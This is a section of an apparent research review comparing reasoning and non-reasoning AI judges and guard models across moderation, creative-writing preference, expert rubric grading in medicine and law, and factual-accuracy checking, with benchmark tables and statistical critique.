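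| Independent rules | 54.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| Invented concepts | 12.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

A guard model trained to reason from a written policy almost never produced a fully correct list when the rules interacted. Breaking the task into parts helped it far more on rules with exceptions than on invented concepts.

These results favour the view that standard benchmarks are too easy, but language models produced the labels in AdaGuard and *SafePyramid*, and people checked only samples. In AdaGuard, models wrote reasoning along with the reference verdicts, so a guard that reasons in a similar way may agree with those verdicts even when they are wrong. The risk is greatest on borderline cases, where models disagree most. The strongest test would repeat Na's comparison on new policies, with labels from people who know how each policy should apply.

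### Reasoning only about difficult cases

The time that reasoning adds depends on how a developer runs the guard. Liu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per query for their 8B reasoning guard and 14 milliseconds for the label-only version, although the reasoning guard wrote 15 times as many tokens. Such short times imply that the system processed many queries at once. Na measured the wait for a single verdict, which was about 10 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL and 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard.

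Waiting time matters most when a guard has to stop a harmful response while the model is still writing it. ResponseGuard can check the text after every sentence, and it stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished. At the same threshold, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which would be too many for most products.

A developer can combine the two kinds of guard. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content that might be relevant, then has an internal reasoning guard review it against a detailed policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation. AdaGuard's automatic mode does something similar within one model, reasoning only on some inputs. On the new policies, its F1 of 88.2 matched that of constant reasoning, and across all the tests it generated about a third less text.

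## Creative writing and other matters of taste

Creative writing is a hard test of whether reasoning helps a judge match human taste, because no document settles which of two good stories is better. In moderation, by contrast, a developer can put the policy in the guard's prompt. Results on two creative writing benchmarks seem to conflict. On one, training a judge to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy by six points. On the other, a judge that reasons scored 29 points above the average scalar reward model. Most of that 29-point gap comes from a single model, and the scalar models in the two studies were trained very differently.

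### Stories ranked by Reddit readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs short stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where readers upvote the stories they like. It labels the story with more upvotes as the better one. The test set has 2,480 pairs posted since 2023, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs.

Raw upvotes make poor labels, partly because older stories have had more time to collect them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was also posted later. They required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25%. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted popularity.

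One prompt was for a story of up to 50 words with a twist ending. In the preferred story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the "microphone", pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the other, Satan finally wins his long fight with God, and the setting turns out to be an asylum. Neither story contains a mistake that a judge could find by working through the text.

Fein and colleagues trained three kinds of judge on the older pairs: a scalar model, a generative model that outputs only the letter of the better story, and a generative model that reasons first. The last learned its reasoning from explanations written by GPT-4.1. The researchers also prompted untrained judges to explain themselves before giving a verdict, showing them each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

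| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best scalar model, trained | 78 |
| Generative model, trained, letter only | 78 |
| Generative model, trained, reasoning first | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 70.0 |
| o4-mini, untrained | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 59.9 |

With 2,480 pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the drop from 78% to 72% is too large to be chance. The drop may shrink in bigger models, because the judges that reasoned improved steadily with size and reached 74%, while the judges that answered with only a letter did about equally well at every size.

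Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds "textual noise" when a model judges a narrative. They measured features of the judges' explanations, drawing on how teachers discuss creative writing, and checked which ones went with correct verdicts. Discussion of the plot was the best predictor, associated with 14.8% higher accuracy, and most other features had little relation to accuracy. These correlations don't show that discussing the plot helps or that the other reasoning does harm. A judge may discuss the plot mainly when one plot is clearly better, and the same pattern would appear if the explanations merely justified verdicts the judges had already reached.

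A simpler explanation for the drop is that a judge that learns to reason like GPT-4.1 may also pick up its taste. GPT-4.1 itself chose the more popular story only 70.2% of the time, and the judge's 72% is closer to that score than to the 78% achievable with the same training pairs. If this explains the drop, the result is weaker evidence about judges that develop their own reasoning.

### Writing scored by trained raters

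In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste by removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Language models wrote all the texts, which span 51 categories, from poems and fantasy to advertisements and product manuals.

An automatic filter first removed the roughly 15% of texts that had serious errors. Eleven trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

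The pairs still differ in more than taste. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Under the scoring guide, a text that scores 1 has significant issues, such as awkward word choice or a rigid template with a subheading over every paragraph. Rejected texts average 1.6 in English and 1.1 in Chinese, which means many pairs match a good text with a visibly flawed one. A judge can find flaws like these by analysing the text, so reasoning can help more here than with the story about the singer.

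The table shows the percentage accuracy of the seven reward models. The three that reason are versions of RM-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write out criteria before judging responses to open-ended requests.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
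| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from a thinking model | Reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-14B, from a thinking model | Reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-7B, from an ordinary model | Reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Ying and colleagues compare a score of 81.8% for generative models that reason with 52.7% for scalar models, and conclude that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning. But 81.8% is the best reasoning model's score in its better language, while 52.7% is an average over four scalar models and both languages. The three reasoning models average 64.6%, or 58.1% without the best one. RM-Mistral, a scalar model, does as well in English as the better of the other two reasoning models.

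All three RM-R1 models reason before they judge, so reasoning alone can't explain why one 7B version scores 25 points higher than the other in English. The higher-scoring version also did better on RMB's everyday requests. The other was built from a mathematics-specialised model, which may explain part of the gap here too. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training the same ordinary model on the same data to give only a verdict, then testing it on these pairs.

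Some of the published figures also need checking. AceMath and the 27B Skywork model have identical English scores in all eight genres, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. The best Chinese score for a reasoning model is 64.5% in the paper's text but 73.3% in its table. The 81.8% result has not been replicated, and it should be, because it is important to the argument.

### Large swings on small genres

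The best RM-R1 model scored from 65.5% on role-playing to 92.0% on poetry in English, and from 56.1% on promotional writing to 86.4% on fiction in Chinese. It beat 50% in every genre in both languages, which the other two RM-R1 models did not. The 14B version scored 45.7% on Chinese promotional writing, though it scored 90.0% on Chinese poetry.

Ying and colleagues see such swings as a sign that models rely on brittle, genre-specific shortcuts. One of their examples is AceMath, which scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the genre has only 11 pairs and that AceMath got two right. With so few pairs, a judge that guessed would often score 15 points above or below 50%.

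The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50%. All the judges saw the same pairs, apparently only 23, so their scores are not independent. Still, when judging scripts, the models seem to share a preference that the raters did not have.

### Untrained thinking judges

The 14 untrained judges averaged about 54% across the two languages. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a non-reasoning model from ByteDance, was the most accurate in English, at 68.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% at high effort. Ying and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning capability and accuracy.

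However, they list DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the standard models, and all three think before they answer. Moving these to the other group leaves few judges that clearly do not think, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of thinking. Comparing related models gives a different impression. Doubao-1.6-thinking scored 58.9% in English and 54.2% in Chinese, about 10 points above ByteDance's Seed-1.6 (48.3% and 45.5%). These are separate models, though, and Seed-1.6 can also turn thinking on automatically.

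LitBench has more closely matched pairs of thinking and non-thinking judges, and there thinking made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored one point above DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini scored 0.2 points below GPT-4.1. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. All four judges explained their choice before giving it, so these results measure only what extended thinking adds to a short explanation.

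On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have favoured qualities that the raters disliked. A bias towards one position could also produce such a score if the text the raters preferred appeared there less than half the time. Judging each pair in both orders rules out that explanation.

### One judge in both modes

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took this precaution when they reused 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, also covers research reports, scientific surveys and other long texts. The creative texts average about 3,500 tokens. The team ran only one judge, Qwen3-32B, with thinking both off and on.

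| Result on the writing pairs (%) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain prompt | 61.6 | 63.9 |
| Accuracy, with a rubric | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Pairs on which swapping the order reversed the choice, plain prompt | 16.0 | 21.3 |

With the plain prompt, thinking produced 12 more correct verdicts out of 526, which could easily be chance. It also made the judge reverse its verdict more often when the order of the two texts was swapped. The judge got 53.6% of pairs right in both orders without thinking and 53.2% with it (accuracy minus half the share of reversed pairs). The small gain in accuracy came from pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders without thinking and right in one order with it. By contrast, thinking made Qwen3-4B reverse fewer of its verdicts on RewardBench, mostly in mathematics and code.

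The effect of thinking varied even more on other long texts. Accuracy on one set of research reports rose from 38.0% to 46.4%, averaged over prompts with and without rubrics and references. On the structure of scientific surveys, accuracy under the plain prompt fell from 57.3% to 39.0%. Average accuracy across all tasks and prompts fell from 57.6% to 52.5%. Some of these losses may be due to limited room for text, because the surveys are very long and answers counted as wrong if the judge ran out of room.

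Newer and larger judges did no better on the writing pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%, all below Qwen3-32B with or without thinking. The order of the texts strongly affected some judges. Swapping it reversed GPT-5.2's choice on 46% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62%. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points but changed the other judges' scores by about a point or less.

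### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The scalar models' scores, 78% on LitBench and 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, differ mostly because the models had different training data. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test pairs. Ying and colleagues used existing models, including AceMath, which was designed to judge mathematics. So LitBench measures how well a scalar model can learn one community's taste, while WritingPreferenceBench measures how well general reward models transfer to creative writing.

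Reward models trained on one group of readers' taste also transfer poorly. When Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, many of them about edits to model-written text, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 66.8% on the fifth. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model rated highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers preferred the higher-rated story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between stories from opposite ends of the ranking, although Fein and colleagues (2025) report in the first version of the paper that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, did no better than chance.

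The labels also measure different things. Reddit upvotes reflect humour, timing and the author's reputation as well as quality, and the site's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. An analysis of LitBench's labels found that readers tended to favour introspection and dark wit and mark down long passages of world-building. A model can learn these preferences from thousands of votes but would have trouble deducing them from two stories. Ying and colleagues' raters used explicit criteria, and a judge that writes out its own criteria may come closer to theirs.

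How a judge learned to reason, whether by reinforcement or by copying another model's explanations, explains less. All three RM-R1 models went through reinforcement learning, but two of them did little better than the scalar models. A newer judge also did well on LitBench with supervised training alone. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write criteria for each request before choosing a text, so that their judgments could be used as rewards for a writing model. For a scary story, the criteria might emphasise atmosphere and a plot twist. The 8B version scored 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training and slightly above the 78% of Fein and colleagues' best models.

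Wei and colleagues did not train a version without the criteria, so the gain over the earlier models could come from a newer base model or from their extra training data. Their table also labels the scores as agreement with proprietary judges, although the comparison figures match LitBench's results, which measure agreement with readers' votes. The result is still evidence against a general rule that judges become less accurate when they write before giving a verdict. General criteria may guide a judge's attention without committing it to an argument for one story. They would then be more like G-Eval's evaluation steps than a chain of thought about the texts.

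### How far people agree

Disagreement between raters limits the score any judge can reach, but neither benchmark reports how much its raters disagreed. LitBench has only vote totals. Ying and colleagues measured agreement during the raters' training but give no figure. Their two-out-of-three rule excludes only some of the pairs where at least one rater scored both texts equally, because if three raters each prefer one of two texts, at least two must agree, even if all of them choose at random. The required one-point gap therefore probably removes more close cases than the rule does.

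Agreement between human judges varies widely on other tasks. Experts scoring research reports in one part of LongJudgeBench agreed 68.4% of the time, while people judging persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed on only 56% of pairs. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research from 1982 in which expert readers largely agreed on how to rank stories and poems, so readers don't necessarily disagree that much about writing.

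One judge matched 80.7% of LitBench's labels, so the highest score the labels allow is at least about that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched 73.1%, could therefore score higher if it knew more about what these readers like. That information is in their votes on thousands of other stories, not in the two stories the judge is comparing.

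## Rubric grading compared with expert graders in medicine and law

Experts in medicine and law can write down much of what a good answer should contain, so several benchmarks give the judge a rubric and ask whether a response meets each criterion. On individual criteria, thinking judges agree with experts about as well as non-thinking judges do, and raising a judge's reasoning effort barely changes its accuracy. The most likely reason is that a detailed rubric already contains the knowledge a judge would otherwise have to recall or work out. When one researcher removed the official answers from a set of exam rubrics, the judges' grades became less reliable and reasoning effort began to make a difference.

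### One broad judgment as many small ones

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The judge reads a conversation and one criterion, and decides whether the chatbot's last reply meets the criterion. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grading prompt, which includes an example criterion requiring the reply to say that iron supplements can cause unpleasant digestive side effects, such as nausea, vomiting and constipation. According to the prompt, a reply that mentions only cramps still passes, because "such as" introduces examples and not a full list. A judge can apply this criterion without knowing anything about iron supplements, since it only has to find the statement in the reply.

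*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 legal and 600 financial tasks written by 182 professionals. In one task, a lawyer asks how to defend a client in New Hampshire who was charged with felony wiretapping because he recorded sound while filming a police officer from his driveway. A response earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, as the prevailing law, and 8 for recognising that the charge requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping statute. It loses points if it mentions *State v. Gerring*. A language-model judge asked only whether the advice was good would have to know these cases or work out the defence without them.

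PRBench's criteria have weights from −10 to 10. If w is a criterion's weight and I is 1 when the response meets the criterion and 0 when it does not, then

score = Σ wI / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric had only the three criteria above, with a penalty of 5 for citing *Gerring*. A response that cited both *Glik* and *Gerring* but ignored intent would score (10 − 5) / 18 = 0.28.

Splitting a judgment into criteria also lets random errors partly cancel. If a rubric has 17 criteria worth 7 points each and a judge gets 11% of them wrong at random, the score of a single response would typically be off by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average over 500 responses by only about 0.003, apart from a slight pull towards the middle of the scale. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so a judge that always reads one kind of criterion too strictly will underrate every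 response that should have met it.

HealthBench's prompt requires the judge to write an explanation before its verdict, and PRBench's prompt is structured similarly, so even a non-thinking judge writes a sentence or two about each criterion.

### Judges and experts in law and finance

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three language models grade responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Each grader judged roughly 3,500 criteria, estimated from the average rubric length. The table gives agreement with the experts. F1 here is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met", so both verdicts count equally.

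| Grader | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, thinking | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1, non-thinking | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The thinking and non-thinking judges agree with experts equally well. By kappa, both agree with an expert slightly more than another expert does. By F1, the experts agree with each other more than the models agree with them, so the safest reading is that the two models and the experts are about equal. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the benchmark's judge because it costs less.

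A score level with human agreement might suggest that the judges had reached a ceiling and thinking had no room to help. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that about half of the criteria are met, that each expert is wrong on a share e of them and the judge on a share a, and that all these errors are independent. Then

kappa between the experts = (1 − 2e)²

kappa between judge and expert = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2a)

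The first formula gives an error rate of about 12% for each expert, and the second gives about 11% for o4-mini and GPT-4.1. A judge that made no errors would have a kappa of 0.77 with each expert, well above 0.60, so this test could have shown a large benefit from thinking if there had been one. However, the 11% estimate assumes that judges' errors are independent of experts' errors. If judges and experts tend to misread the same criteria, the judges' real error rate is higher.

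The comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking, because o4-mini and GPT-4.1 are different models. If o4-mini would be the weaker model without its reasoning, thinking may be compensating for that weakness.

Breaking legal advice into criteria seems to help people agree. A kappa of 0.589 corresponds to agreement on about 80% of criteria if half of them are met, whereas the two law graduates who compared whole arguments for Suttle and Lillis agreed on 56% of pairs. But the tasks differ in other ways, and agreement on criteria doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters. Akyürek and colleagues separately asked experts who had not written a task whether each of its criteria was accurate and relevant, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

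### Judges and physicians on medical criteria

Akyürek and colleagues report higher agreement for PRBench than was reported for HealthBench, both between models and experts and between experts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes a test of more recent judges on 406 HealthBench criterion judgments, with the physicians' majority verdict as the label. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the label 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.4%, and all three reason before answering.

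At least three physicians had graded 50 of these items, so the judges can be compared with them. A physician matched the verdict of the others about 87% of the time. When the judges graded the whole rubric at once, Gemini matched that verdict 86.5% of the time, DeepSeek 81.7% and Luna 62.7%. Only Luna was clearly worse than the physicians, and only in this mode, by somewhere between 5 and 46 points. The 50 items come from just 20 replies, so one or two unusual replies could have changed the result. Still, it suggests that the choice of judge can matter a good deal even when all the judges use extended thinking.

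Zhou and colleagues compared five graders with experts on 940 criteria while choosing a judge for reinforcement learning. They then used each grader to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical conversations. The last column gives each trained model's score on 500 HealthBench conversations, as judged by GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.4 before training.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | F1 | Trained model's score |
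|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, non-thinking version | 0.74 | 0.90 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.76 | 0.90 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, thinking | 0.74 | 0.88 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 0.80 | 0.91 | 56.6 |

The only thinking model agreed with the experts no better than two smaller non-thinking models. With 940 criteria, each kappa has a standard error of at least 0.02, so these three models' scores of 0.74 to 0.76 are effectively equal. The largest non-thinking model did best. As in PRBench, no model appears both with and without thinking. Also, gpt-oss could vary how much it reasoned, so it may have reasoned very little about easy criteria.

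The last column suggests that kappa alone is not enough to judge a grader. Two graders with a kappa of 0.74 produced models that scored 48.9 and 56.6. Errors that all reward the same bad habit can do more harm in training than scattered ones, and kappa does not distinguish between the two. Differences between training runs may also explain some of the gap.

### Graders that write no reasoning

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared reasoning judges with two classifiers that write nothing. Jev, from TypeSafe, and the Decider, from Perplexity, read a response with its criteria and return a probability for each permitted answer. The study covers 5,003 criterion judgments with human labels, in nine sets drawn from seven benchmarks. Two sets, the HealthBench replies and students' chemistry answers from the RiceChem benchmark, have yes-or-no criteria. The other seven, which cover learners' essays,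 conversations and chatbot answers, mostly use rating scales.

Each classifier was compared with three language models on nine sets, making 27 comparisons. Jev was clearly more accurate than the language model in four and clearly less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two yes-or-no sets.

| Judge | Medical replies | Chemistry answers |
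|---|---|---|
| Jev, no reasoning | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Decider, no reasoning | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4 | 79.2 |

The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the classifiers, depending on the model and on whether it graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

A classifier can therefore often replace a reasoning judge on rubrics, but the result doesn't show whether reasoning helped the language models, because Rao and Callison-Burch ran none of them with reasoning off. The classifiers also benefited from specialised training. The Decider's training data included labels from another model in the GPT-5.6 family and human ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks in the test. TypeSafe has not disclosed how it trained Jev.

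### Raising the effort setting

The researchers repeated all 5,003 judgments with the language models set to high reasoning effort and compared the results with the first run, in which Luna and Gemini had used medium effort by default. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Material | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
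| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | +0.1 | +2.5 | −1.9 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Whole conversations (FED) | −1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | +1.9 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | −3.1 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Replies about a topic (USR) | +1.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Replies in a persona (USR) | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
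| All nine sets | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 comparisons and fell in 15. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only Gemini's gain on learners' essays was statistically significant. On the medical replies, the margins of error rule out a gain of more than 4 points for Luna or DeepSeek and more than about 1 point for Gemini.

Luna wrote 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens at high effort and Gemini 3.0 times as many, so the comparison did test the effect of more reasoning on these two models. DeepSeek wrote only 1.2 times as many, probably because its default was already close to high. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also ran DeepSeek at medium effort, where its accuracy over the nine sets was about 0.3 points lower than at high.

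High effort changed Luna's verdicts no more than rerunning it at the default setting did. On a sample of 529 judgments, Luna repeated its original verdict 83.7% of the time at high effort and 83.6% of the time when rerun at the default setting. Gemini repeated 94.0% of its verdicts at high effort and 97.0% at the default setting, so the extra reasoning did change about 3% of its verdicts, but without making them more accurate overall.

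Higher effort did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's judging of proofs, and these results extend that finding to material without a reference solution. They don't show what happens below medium effort.

### Errors that judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges usually make the same mistakes. This suggests that the mistakes don't come mainly from careless reading, which should produce different mistakes in different judges. In each of the seven sets with rating scales, they took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' answers. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

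Some of that overlap would occur even if the judges' errors on particular items were unrelated. If all judges tend to give a 3 to essays that people rated 4, they will often agree on a wrong 3 even when nothing in that essay misled them. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. The expected overlap was 50.3%, about half of what they observed.

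High effort made no difference, and 97.2% of the verdicts repeated Jev's error. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. On the medical replies, they repeated Jev's most confident errors in 32 of 36 verdicts. They repeated 44.4% of the Decider's, against an expected 24.8%.

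Some of these may not be real errors. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. When raters disagree, the majority label may be close to arbitrary, and if five judges all choose the other answer, that answer may be reasonable. The judges also shared errors on some items where the raters were unanimous, so disputed labels don't explain all of the shared errors.

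Another possible cause is that the written rubric leaves out conventions that human essay raters know. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the three language models put at most 4.2% there. People who grade learners' essays usually learn from training and examples how good an essay has to be for a 4, and the written description of that level may not include this standard. Rao and Callison-Burch propose this explanation but call it exploratory, because they inferred the missing conventions from the judges' errors. It fits the limits of extended thinking described at the start, since a judge can't learn how strict the raters were by reasoning about an essay. Gemini's one significant gain from high effort was on these essays, where its accuracy rose from about 30% to 32%, while a human rater matched the other raters 51.4% of the time. The Decider reached 51.0%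 with no reasoning, which Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain.

Shared errors limit what a developer can gain by combining judges. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items, and no panel was clearly more accurate than its best member at any effort setting. Shared errors also make agreement between judges a poor guide to accuracy. Two judges that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no criteria will agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent and 100% of the time if their errors are identical.

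### Official answers as a substitute for thinking

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measures how well judges agree with one another but uses no human graders. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in subjects such as Chinese, mathematics, chemistry and civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

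Effort mattered much more for writing answers than for grading them. Luna's answers earned 79.0% of full marks at low effort and 93.4% at high effort, though Sonnet's did not improve. When the models acted as judges, each one's average score differed by at most 0.6% of full marks between effort settings. In a single round of grading, the averages varied a little more (Luna's was 87.3% at low effort and 88.9% at medium), but they did not rise or fall steadily with effort.

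The average could stay the same while some grades rose and others fell, so Lin also compared the scores that the two cheapest and two most expensive judges gave each answer. Replacing the expensive pair with the cheap one changed an answer's score by 1.9% of full marks on average and by 16.7% at most. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the most capable models in the study, gave much the same scores as the cheaper judges.

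More effort did make the grading more consistent. When Luna graded the same answer three times, the standard deviation of its scores was 8.0% of full marks at low effort and 3.8% at high effort. For Sonnet, it fell from 3.8% to 2.6%. This matters when a developer needs a fair grade for one student's answer. In a benchmark with hundreds of answers, random variation of this size mostly averages out, so the extra effort helps little.

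Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions and had the judges grade the same answers again. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but not the detailed criteria and levels. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges therefore agreed about as much with only the official answer as with the full rubric, but this finding concerns only nine of the questions, because the examiners had published no official answer for the other three, which were essays.

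A fall in the intraclass correlation can be partly due to scores bunching together. On six further questions without published criteria, mostly essays and translations, the correlation was only 0.466, although the judges' scores for the same answer were no further apart than on questions with detailed rubrics. The judges had given nearly every answer about the same mark, so small disagreements made up a larger share of the variation. When Lin removed the official answers, scores also bunched together on questions that a judge could check only against those answers, with the spread shrinking to about a third of what it had been. The spread did not shrink on a mathematics question and one civics question, which a judge could work out without the official answer.

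Reasoning effort began to matter when the judges didn't have the official answer. Lin measured how far each judge's scores moved from the average that all the judges had given with the full rubric. Luna's scores moved by 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort, a reduction of about a fifth. Thinking can partly replace an official answer, but it was a poor substitute here, probably because many questions depended on facts or on what the examiners chose to accept.

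A reference answer also doesn't fully replace thinking. The small Qwen3 judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested on RewardBench was more accurate with thinking than with a reference answer, mainly in the category that is largely code. A reference answer reduces the need for thinking most when a grader can mark a response by looking for particular statements, as with most of the HealthBench and PRBench criteria quoted above.

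Lin's evidence of accuracy is limited to two simple checks. The judges always gave zero to a blank sheet, and they gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. These easy cases don't show whether a human examiner would have given a half-right answer the same partial credit. Given how often the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study made the same mistakes, judges could agree closely on partly correct answers and still share a bias.

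### Criteria that leave the judgment to the judge

Some rubric criteria are less specific than the one about iron supplements. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for subjects outside medicine, and their instructions include a sample criterion that deducts 5 points if a response contains factual errors or misinformation. This criterion is nearly as hard to judge as the broad question because the judge has to find the errors itself.

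Clinical opinions raise the same difficulty, because a judge can check factual grounding against the case report but needs clinical judgment to decide whether a treatment plan is sound. In *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), language models write second opinions on 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The rubric covers criteria such as factual grounding, coherent reasoning, patient management and safety. Physicians rated opinions on 110 of the cases, and Bokov and colleagues used these ratings to calibrate a language-model judge one criterion at a time before it graded opinions on the other 190.

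Calibrating each criterion separately makes sense if judges are too strict on some criteria and accurate on others. Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern in their rating scales. The criteria on which judges gave the lowest scores relative to people were also the ones on which they fell furthest short of human raters' accuracy (rank correlation 0.92). When the researchers shifted each criterion's scores by the judges' average error on it, estimated from the other items, the correlation dropped to 0.16. A modest number of expert grades can therefore correct a consistent difference in strictness, which higher effort barely changed, but not errors that come from misunderstanding individual cases.

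The reliability of Bokov and colleagues' own results depends on how well their judge was calibrated. The judge gave higher marks to opinions in a structured format, most of all for management, where they averaged 2.74 compared with 2.44 for free-form opinions. If the judge scores a clearly laid-out plan higher than physicians would, some of that difference reflects the format rather than better care.

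## Thinking compared with retrieval for judging factual accuracy

A rubric criterion that deducts points for any factual error requires the judge to find the errors. If the judge doesn't know the relevant facts, thinking cannot supply them, but a search engine or a set of documents can. In the experiments below, good sources usually improved fact-checking far more than thinking did. Thinking helped mainly when the model had evidence or already knew something relevant. Only one study varied both thinking and search in fact-checking, and its search tool almost never cited a source.

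### One long answer, claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes a long biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions *The Devil's Advocate* and adds, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford." A judge could check the facts in the biography as follows.

| Step | What happens to the sentence | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Split | It becomes a separate claim | Reasoning about the text |
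| Complete | "The film" becomes "*The Devil's Advocate*" | Reasoning about the text |
| Select | The judge decides that the claim needs checking | Reasoning about the text |
| Search | The judge looks up who directed the film | Outside evidence |
| Compare | The judge checks whether the results name Hackford | Reasoning about the evidence |
| Combine | The claim counts towards the share that the evidence supports | Arithmetic |

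These are roughly the steps of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE searches Google, and a language model performs most of the other steps. Reasoning can improve the search query, but only the search results can supply facts the judge never learned.

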